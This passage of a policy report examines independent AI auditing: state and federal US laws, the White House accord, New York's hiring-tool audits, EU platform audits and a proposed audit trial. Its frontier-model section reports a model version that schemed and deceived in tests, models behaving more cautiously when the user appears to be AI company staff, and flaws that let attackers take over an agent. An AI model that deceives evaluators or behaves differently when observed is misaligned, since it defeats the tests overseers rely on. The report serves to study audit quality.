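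Both laws are weaker than earlier versions of the bills. One draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, whereas the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. A California State Assembly analysis shows that in July SB 813 also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", which is not in the final text.

Virginia considered licensing IVOs but chose to study the idea first. The original bill, as VPAP (2026) summarises it, would have let the state's IT agency license them. The law that passed, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible, and to consider licensing only if it recommends a framework. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*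 describes this as an instruction to recommend licensing legislation, which overstates what the law requires. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised lawmakers on them.

The commission's report was due by 1 November 2026 and had apparently not appeared by early December. Its remit is limited to standards that prevent personal injury and property damage, so even a full licensing scheme might not cover people who audit hiring tools.

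### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is two pages long and creates no legal duties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. White House statements in December name SpaceX instead of xAI, which SpaceX owns. Microsoft and Amazon are not on either list. The accord describes four layers:

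1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

This is close to the Three Lines Model, with an outside auditor added. When Stelling and colleagues compared companies' published safety policies in 2025, three of the signatories, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, scored 0% on internal audit. At those companies, the second and fourth layers could therefore change more than the third. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

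On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
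| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Oddly, each company is due to hire its auditor at least a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor would check. This could work if the auditor helps identify gaps early, but it would then be advising on controls that it later has to judge. The accord also sets no date by which an auditor must finish, as Stan points out, and doesn't define who qualifies as one. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a narrow contract with a weak auditor on 30 December.

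The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying the auditor will "monitor model safety". Monitoring is continuous, but the accord itself calls for an assessment of whether controls work, which could be done in a single visit. Each company and its auditor will have to settle in their contract which of the two the auditor will provide.

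### Three federal bills

Many campaigners think promises like these are too weak. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking for safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits.

By early December, three serious AI bills were before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The bills differ in how they would use evaluators.

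| Bill | Who evaluates | What the evaluation is for |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government staff inside AI companies | Checking models against government standards before internal or external use |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Informing a decision on whether to license a model for release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | IVOs | Overseeing developers, without binding federal safety standards |

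SAFE would leave private assurers with the smallest role. Developers wouldn't pay its evaluators, but the government would have to compete with the companies to hire them. MONITOR would give IVOs the most influence, because a developer couldn't release a model without approval. It would also give developers the strongest reason to look for a lenient IVO, unless someone else chose the IVO.

FRONTIER has changed most. Under a forerunner published in June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, would have licensed the IVOs, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. The July version required outside audits of the largest developers. It also required the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on whether auditors remained independent of the companies they audited, according to *Congress moves at tech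 pace*, a commentary on that version. No state law described here has a comparable check on the audit industry as a whole.

ARI objected that the July bill would have overridden state laws immediately, even though the bill's private assurance market would take years to set up. Until then, developers could have escaped state rules without having a federal auditor. None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws, so Illinois's audits could go ahead whichever of them passed.

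All three are a long way from becoming law. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if SAFE passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### Whether to wait for standards

Illinois has a mandate without settled standards, and California is developing criteria without a mandate. Each has chosen a different risk.

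The case for setting standards before requiring audits is that a legal duty doesn't create a reliable test. OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation includes third-party audits, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, replied that the blueprint's most important requirements rely on methods that "do not yet exist". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) similarly says that it is very difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because there were no standards, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-written summary of a hearing. The objection is fair, although the Chamber's members include companies that might have to pay for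 audits.

An auditor without good criteria will tend to check what is easy to check, such as whether a policy exists, whether a manager signed it and whether staff attended the training. A company could pass all of these checks even if its dangerous-capability tests were useless. Its clean report might then make customers less worried than they should be.

Early mandates can also entrench the first audit firms to win work. If eight developers meet Illinois's thresholds and each pays $1 million a year, the market is worth $8 million, perhaps enough for three or four serious audit firms. Only those firms will have seen how frontier developers work from the inside. Their methods may become the "best practices" that later auditors are legally expected to follow, and newcomers would have to match those methods without having seen them.

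The EU's experience gives some support to this side. The EU set its deadlines before it had its standards, and then had to postpone the duties by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for products. A supplier that paid to prepare the CV tool for August 2026 spent its money too soon, while one that ignored the deadline lost nothing, so both may be less inclined to believe the next deadline.

The argument for requiring audits before standards are mature is that standards rarely mature without practice. A standards committee needs to know which tests find real faults, how often two auditors disagree and how much an audit costs, and it can learn this only from audits. If firms won't buy audits until standards exist, neither will develop. Britain has relied mainly on voluntary demand since 2021, and its government still called the market nascent in 2025. This doesn't prove that a mandate would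 have done better, but it suggests that waiting has drawbacks.

Waiting also lets the companies design the checks. The groups that signed ARI's letter argue that voluntary commitments go only as far as technology companies allow. The accord supports their argument, because each signatory can choose an auditor, agree on a scope and keep the report private.

A law can impose some duties before tests are mature. An auditor can already check whether a developer ran the evaluations it promised, whether anyone overruled the results, and whether the published account matches the internal one. A law can also require access, a named auditor and a description of the method. Setting a pass mark for dangerous capabilities is much harder, so a legislature could reasonably leave that until later.

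Illinois has mostly followed this path, and it gave developers nearly 18 months' notice. The main gap is in how it treats frameworks. The state could narrow this gap by making auditors report where a developer's thresholds are weaker than its competitors', which requires no agreed pass mark. From 2029, the state's emergency management agency must publish a yearly report recommending any changes to the law, so there will be regular chances to correct it.

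California's criteria for assessors are due on 1 January 2028, the same day Illinois's audit duty begins. Illinois developers will probably want to use those criteria to choose an auditor, but may have to start looking before the criteria exist.

The problem is easier for the CV tool because ISO/IEC 24027 describes ways to measure bias, and there are enough suppliers and employers to support many auditors. A legislature could require a published measurement now and debate the acceptable gap later. But publication alone may not change much, as New York City's narrow law on hiring tools suggests.

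### Whether a pass should protect a firm in court

The early version of SB 813 would have given developers a presumption in their favour when someone sued over a certified model, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. This would have been a large concession, because California law normally holds people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill.

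The final law gives developers much less. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to meet such a standard doesn't by itself create liability.

Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly offers protection on easier terms. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if it met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol. Publishing a protocol is much less demanding than having an outsider confirm that the company follows it.

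There are decent arguments for a legal shield. It removes a firm's fear that an audit report will be used against it, and it gives a small supplier some certainty about what it must do to protect itself from a ruinous claim. It also costs the government nothing, which makes it attractive where a mandate has no chance of passing.

But a shield rewards suppliers for having an audit, whether or not the audit finds anything. In the earlier CV tool example, there is a 4% chance after internal checks that the tool has a serious defect, which would cost the supplier £2 million and applicants £3 million. A careful audit costs £50,000 and halves that chance. Suppose there is also a token audit that costs £5,000 and catches nothing, and that applicants can always recover their losses unless a shield stops them. The table shows how much better or worse off the supplier would be with each audit than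 with none.

| | No shield | Full shield after any audit | Audit counts only as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful audit | +£50,000 | +£110,000 | +£80,000 |
| Token audit | −£5,000 | +£115,000 | +£7,000 |

Without a shield, the supplier buys the careful audit because the £50,000 fee saves it £40,000 in its own expected losses and £60,000 in expected compensation. With a full shield, either audit removes all £120,000 of expected compensation, so the supplier does slightly better with the token one. Applicants then bear the whole £120,000, and the tool is no safer than before.

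The third column shows what happens if a court examines the audit and cuts the compensation by half after a careful one but by only a tenth after a token one. The careful audit is then clearly the better purchase. This is roughly California's approach, and it depends on judges and juries being able to tell the two apart. If they cut compensation by more than about 70% after a token audit, the supplier would again prefer the token one.

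Applicants rarely win such cases. Suppose they recover their losses only one time in ten. Without a shield, the supplier would then lose £4,000 by buying the careful audit, so it wouldn't buy one. With a full shield, it would gain £2,000 from the careful audit but £7,000 from the token one. A shield can therefore lead to a careful audit that wouldn't otherwise happen, but only if someone keeps token auditors out of the market. Neither California's IVO criteria nor its register exists yet, so the state was probably right to drop the presumption.

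A legislature could also offer a narrower protection by stopping claimants from using an audit report to prove that a firm knew about a fault, provided the firm fixed the fault within, say, 60 days. This would remove much of the fear of looking for problems and still let injured people sue. SAFE would instead make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would make a careful audit more valuable to a developer even without such protection.

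### What each design asks of firms

| | Developer | Deployer | Assurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Complete the assessment, keep technical documentation, monitor the system after sale | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs | Win approval as a notified body, for biometrics and regulated products |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a framework, follow it, hire an auditor and publish the report | Nothing | Show competence, avoid financial ties, describe the method and sign the report |
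| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing | Nothing | Apply to be an IVO if it wishes; register before doing covered audits from 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing until the legislature acts |
| White House accord | Set up the four layers, for signatories only | Nothing | Whatever its contract with the developer requires |
| Federal bills | Allow evaluations by the government or an IVO | No main role | Qualify as an IVO under MONITOR or FRONTIER |

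A frontier developer can prepare for most of these at once with a written framework, records of each evaluation and of who acted on it, and an auditor with no financial interest in the company. A developer that hires its auditor for the December deadline could save trouble by writing Illinois's conditions into the contract, since a company large enough to sign the accord will probably need an Illinois audit a year later.

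Assurers face more uncertainty because the jurisdictions are creating different qualifications. A firm that tests hiring tools has no reason to become a notified body, since EU law lets suppliers of those tools assess themselves. It may need to register in California, and to do frontier work in Illinois it needs a track record with safety specialists, which will be hard for a new firm to get. Almost any assurer could reasonably start by writing down its methods and conflict-of-interest rules, because both Illinois and California ask for them.

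Deployers get the least attention in the American laws. The employer with the CV tool gains nothing directly from Illinois's audits or the accord, and California doesn't require the tool's supplier to be audited. If the employer hires in the EU, from 2 December 2027 it will have to keep the tool's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that a high-risk AI system is involved in decisions about them. If it puts its own name on the tool or changes it substantially, it will also take on the supplier's duties, including the conformity assessment. If it wants an independent bias audit, it will still have to ask for one in its contract with the supplier.

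## Evidence on whether assurance works

Since July 2023, a New York City law has required independent bias audits for many automated hiring tools. An EU law requires audits of the largest online platforms, which published their first audit reports at the end of 2024. Researchers have examined both laws.

*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) points out that an audit only produces information, which someone else has to use. A bias audit of the CV tool could therefore fail in four ways. It might never happen, the auditor might get the wrong answer, the supplier might ignore a correct one, or the supplier's changes might not help applicants.

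| Question | Main evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Are assessments done? | Searches for published audits in New York; EU platforms' reports | How many New York employers needed an audit |
| Are they accurate? | Reviews of New York's audits; the World Privacy Forum's review of measures; outside tests of frontier models | How often a second assurer would agree |
| Do firms act on them? | Two rounds of EU reports; a few fixes that AI developers have announced | What firms would have changed anyway |
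| Does harm fall? | The trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat | Whether the same is true of AI |

Surveys of firms and Singapore's pilot help less here, because the surveys mostly record opinions and the pilot's organisers didn't collect test scores.

### What New York City requires

Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check it every year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates how often each group scores above the median. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate each group's impact ratio, which Fairly also used in Singapore's pilot. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500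 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination (the "four-fifths" rule of thumb), but an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the law. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability, so a CV tool that ranks disabled applicants too low could get perfect ratios.

Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. For example, an employer that gives a CV tool's score 60% of the weight and the recruiter's opinion 40% needs an audit, but wouldn't need one if it reversed the weights.

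### Looking for the audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for these audits in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

That 5% isn't a compliance rate, because nobody outside these companies knows how many needed an audit. If the researchers found no audit, the employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside it, or may have an audit that it hasn't posted or has posted somewhere hard to find. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.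 The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses.

Some employers have a good reason to keep an audit private. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the maximum fine, which the researchers put at $547,500 a year. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit.

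The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios the researchers found were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, but auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break that rule. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the search began, though it may have stopped using the tool.

### How good the published audits were

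A larger study suggests that even the published audits deserve caution. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

This is compatible with the earlier nine in 386. The reports in the Cornell study contained about 30 ratios each on average. If every ratio had a 2.3% chance of being low, about half of the reports would include at least one:

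1 − (1 − 9/386)^30 ≈ 51%

Some of the audits could hardly have detected bias. The law lets auditors use invented test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that includes little or no data on its own applicants.

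Missing information is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and had to leave them out. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. If another 30 applicants didn't state their sex, and all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the true ratio is much lower:

(45 ÷ 130) ÷ (50 ÷ 100) = 0.69

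Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, which they acknowledge is unlikely, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The share falls to 28% if the missing applicants have the same mix of backgrounds as the others, but that still leaves a lot of doubt about audits that look clean.

Most of these faults are legal. An auditor can follow New York's rules carefully and still produce a report from which an applicant learns almost nothing, so better auditors would solve only part of the problem.

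The researchers found 2024 successors to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year. Some employers may have stopped using the tools. Others posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, which made it hard to see whether anything had improved.

### The comptroller's review

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The enforcing agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in that time, according to the news site Hoodline (2026).

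The low number probably reflects the complaints system more than the tools. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of those calls never reached the right agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

The agency had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including doubts about auditors' independence and methods. This is the closest thing in New York to two inspectors checking the same work. One company can have several potential violations, and not all of them may be actual violations, so the count doesn't show how many companies broke the law. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had posted audits,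 so the review can't show how many employers wrongly posted nothing.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the agency saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and said limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The agency accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full, including better complaint handling and more help from the city's technology office. It declined to look for violations proactively or to study why so few people complained. These refusals matter most because an employer that posts nothing will come to the agency's attention only if an applicant complains. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, carries out these bias audits, so stricter enforcement would probably bring it more work.

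The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026). The law firm expects the agency to scrutinise algorithmic decisions, pricing and subscriptions. Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in an autumn speech, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. A bill introduced in the city council in May would create an office with an online portal for complaints about AI.

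More inspectors could find bad audits and push more employers to post their audits, but they couldn't make an employer fix a biased tool, because Local Law 144 sets no passing score. No one knows whether hiring in New York has become fairer. *Null Compliance* concludes that the law's design makes this impossible to tell, because researchers can't see which employers use the tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, which may provide some of the missing facts.

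### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit at least once a year. The audits are only partly AI assurance because they cover many duties, such as handling reports of illegal content. But they also check compliance with rules on the algorithms that recommend posts and target advertising.

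The audits required by the EU's Digital Services Act do get done. Nineteen providers published reports in the first round. In the second, in late 2025, only the reports for Temu and one pornography site were missing, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The most likely reason for the difference from New York is that the European Commission names the platforms the law covers, so a platform can't decide for itself that it is exempt.

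The results are harder to trust. According to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, auditors must base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform's own managers use to judge compliance. An auditor who thinks a benchmark is too weak can add a comment to a positive conclusion but can't substitute a stronger benchmark. As with developers' safety frameworks in Illinois, a platform that sets itself an easy target can pass. Audit firms and platforms had both asked for this rule, which saves auditors from deciding what a vague law means but also makes a pass weak evidence of compliance with that law.

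Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, found that without clear standards, the value of the first DSA audits depended on which firm did them and how it defined key terms. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) adds that auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law or examine the wider risks of recommendation systems. Both papers compare auditors of different platforms, so they can't show how much two firms would disagree about the same platform.

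The social network X came closest to providing such a test. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than most and gave unfavourable opinions on duties that the Commission was already investigating. X then hired a different firm, BDO. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) interprets this as X replacing its auditor instead of following the auditor's advice. X may have had other reasons, and the two firms audited different years. Still, other auditors can see that FTI lost the client after writing a critical report.

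There is some discouraging evidence on whether platforms fix what auditors find. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared the second-round reports of 21 platforms and two search engines. Many platforms still had difficulty with their terms and conditions, their systems for reporting illegal content and their transparency reports, as they had the year before. Auditors gave more negative opinions on content moderation than on any other area. But some platforms may have fixed old faults while auditors looked harder and found new ones. Counting how many of the first round's recommendations each platform had carried out would test this better than comparing totals.

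Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined audits of the rules on recommendation systems, advertising based on sensitive data, and the profiling of children. They say that little is known even about the narrower question of whether these audits make algorithms comply with the law.

### The 38% of tools with faulty measures

An audit can also go wrong because its method is faulty. For the World Privacy Forum's *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed 18 AI governance tools that governments and international organisations used or promoted, including guidance and frameworks as well as software. Of these, 38% included methods of measuring or improving fairness and explainability that other research had found to be unsuitable or ineffective.

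The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes one of the problems as "off-label" use, a medical term for prescribing a drug to treat something it wasn't approved for. For example, a ratio designed to screen for discrimination in American hiring may not suit a medical tool in another country. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* notes that some of the methods came from companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google, which also build the kinds of systems the methods measure.

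Thirty-eight per cent of the 18 tools is about seven. The 18 weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 61%. The review is also three years old, so the figure is a poor guide to what share of today's methods are faulty. But it does show that official endorsement doesn't guarantee that a measure works.

### What outsiders have found in frontier models

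Outside evaluators of frontier models have found faults. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had discovered two new security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. When combined with an attack on the model itself, the flaws let an intruder take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence on two of the four questions, because the outsiders found flaws that the developer had missed and the developer acted on them.

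Other findings have confirmed what the developer already knew. In 2025, Apollo Research advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often in tests. Anthropic reported that its own staff had seen similar behaviour in that version, and that it had largely fixed the cause before release.

Two cases are too few to show how often outsiders find something new. Developers also have more reason to publicise a fault they fixed in a day than one they left unfixed. Brundage and colleagues point out that the public usually can't tell whether a developer softened or withheld a negative finding.

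A more recent finding casts doubt on some of the tests. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models tended to answer users who appeared to be AI company employees more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning. The effects were small on average, but a developer's staff could see a slightly more careful model than the public does, and so might an outside evaluator whom the model recognises.

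With older models, testers could sometimes catch this by reading the model's written reasoning, which included guesses about who the user was. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says these guesses are no longer visible in newer models. So a useful check stopped working on new models, even though nobody had found a fault in it. A supplier can update an old result by running the test again, but rerunning a test that no longer detects the behaviour gives false comfort.

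Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants evaluators to sample how a model behaves when nothing indicates that it is being tested. Steinhardt objects that sampling random conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Evaluators probably need both samples of ordinary use, which show how often a known fault occurs, and deliberate tests, which can uncover a fault that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Brundage and colleagues also want evaluators to list the assumptions behind every finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

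### A trial that could answer all four questions

None of these studies compares similar AI systems with and without an independent assessment, or has two assurers assess the same system without seeing each other's findings. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public research on audit quality. One trial of hiring tools could provide much of this missing evidence for those tools. The figures below are assumptions that a small pilot would need to check.

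1. **Recruit 120 suppliers and draw lots.** Sixty get a free £50,000 bias audit. The other 60 get £5,000 for giving researchers access to their tools, and no free audit for a year.
2. **Measure every tool before the audits begin.** A separate research team submits 2,000 pairs of CVs to each tool. The CVs in a pair are identical except that one mentions a disability. The team records the gap in pass rates and keeps it from both suppliers and assurers.
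3. **Audit the first 60 tools.** For 20 of them, chosen at random, a second assurer repeats the whole job independently.
4. **Follow the suppliers for a year.** All 120 keep a log of changes to their tools, and the research team then measures the gap again with new CVs.

The number of completed audits would show whether suppliers offered a free audit go through with it. Comparing the assurers' findings with each other and with the research team's would show how accurate the assurers are. The logs would show whether suppliers acted on the findings, and the change in the gap would show whether applicants were better off.

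The trial has to be this large because tools differ so much. Suppose the gaps have a standard deviation of five percentage points and an audit reduces the average gap by two. For an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² ÷ 2² = 98 suppliers

Adjusting for each tool's gap at the start reduces the number of tools needed in each group. If that gap has a correlation of 0.7 with the gap a year later, the number falls from 98 to 98 × (1 − 0.7²), or 50. Starting with 60 in each group allows for ten to drop out.

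The audits and payments would cost £4.3 million, about two fifths of the UK government's £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The research team's time would be extra. The repeat audits would give only a rough idea of how often assurers disagree. If five of the 20 pairs reached different verdicts, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 49%. Repeating all 60 audits would add £2 million and narrow that range to about 15% to 38%, if the same 25% of pairs disagreed.

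Step 2 raises an ethical problem because the team can't reasonably stay silent for a year if it discovers that a tool rejects nearly every disabled applicant. It could agree in advance to warn any supplier whose tool has a gap above 15 points, whichever group the supplier is in. Some unaudited suppliers would then fix their tools too, which would make the audits look less effective than they are. The trial also wouldn't measure what recruiters do after they see the scores. Suppliers who volunteer may be more willing than others to fix faults.

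The EU's rules allow a cheaper but weaker test of internal assurance. Suppliers will have to assess their own recruitment tools from 2 December 2027. Researchers could measure the same tools before and after that date, and compare them with tools sold only outside the EU. They would need to start soon, because suppliers may change their tools well before the deadline.

There are too few frontier developers for a trial like this, but a developer and an outside evaluator could each write down the faults they find before they compare notes. Suppose the developer lists 30 serious faults and the evaluator 20, with 12 on both lists. The evaluator has found eight that the developer missed. The overlap also gives an estimate of how many faults exist in total:

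30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50

The two lists contain 38 different faults, so about 12 would remain undiscovered, and probably more if both teams tend to find the same easy ones. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving embedded outside evaluators about the same access as the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish what they find. If both teams sealed their lists before each release, those evaluators could also publish this comparison.
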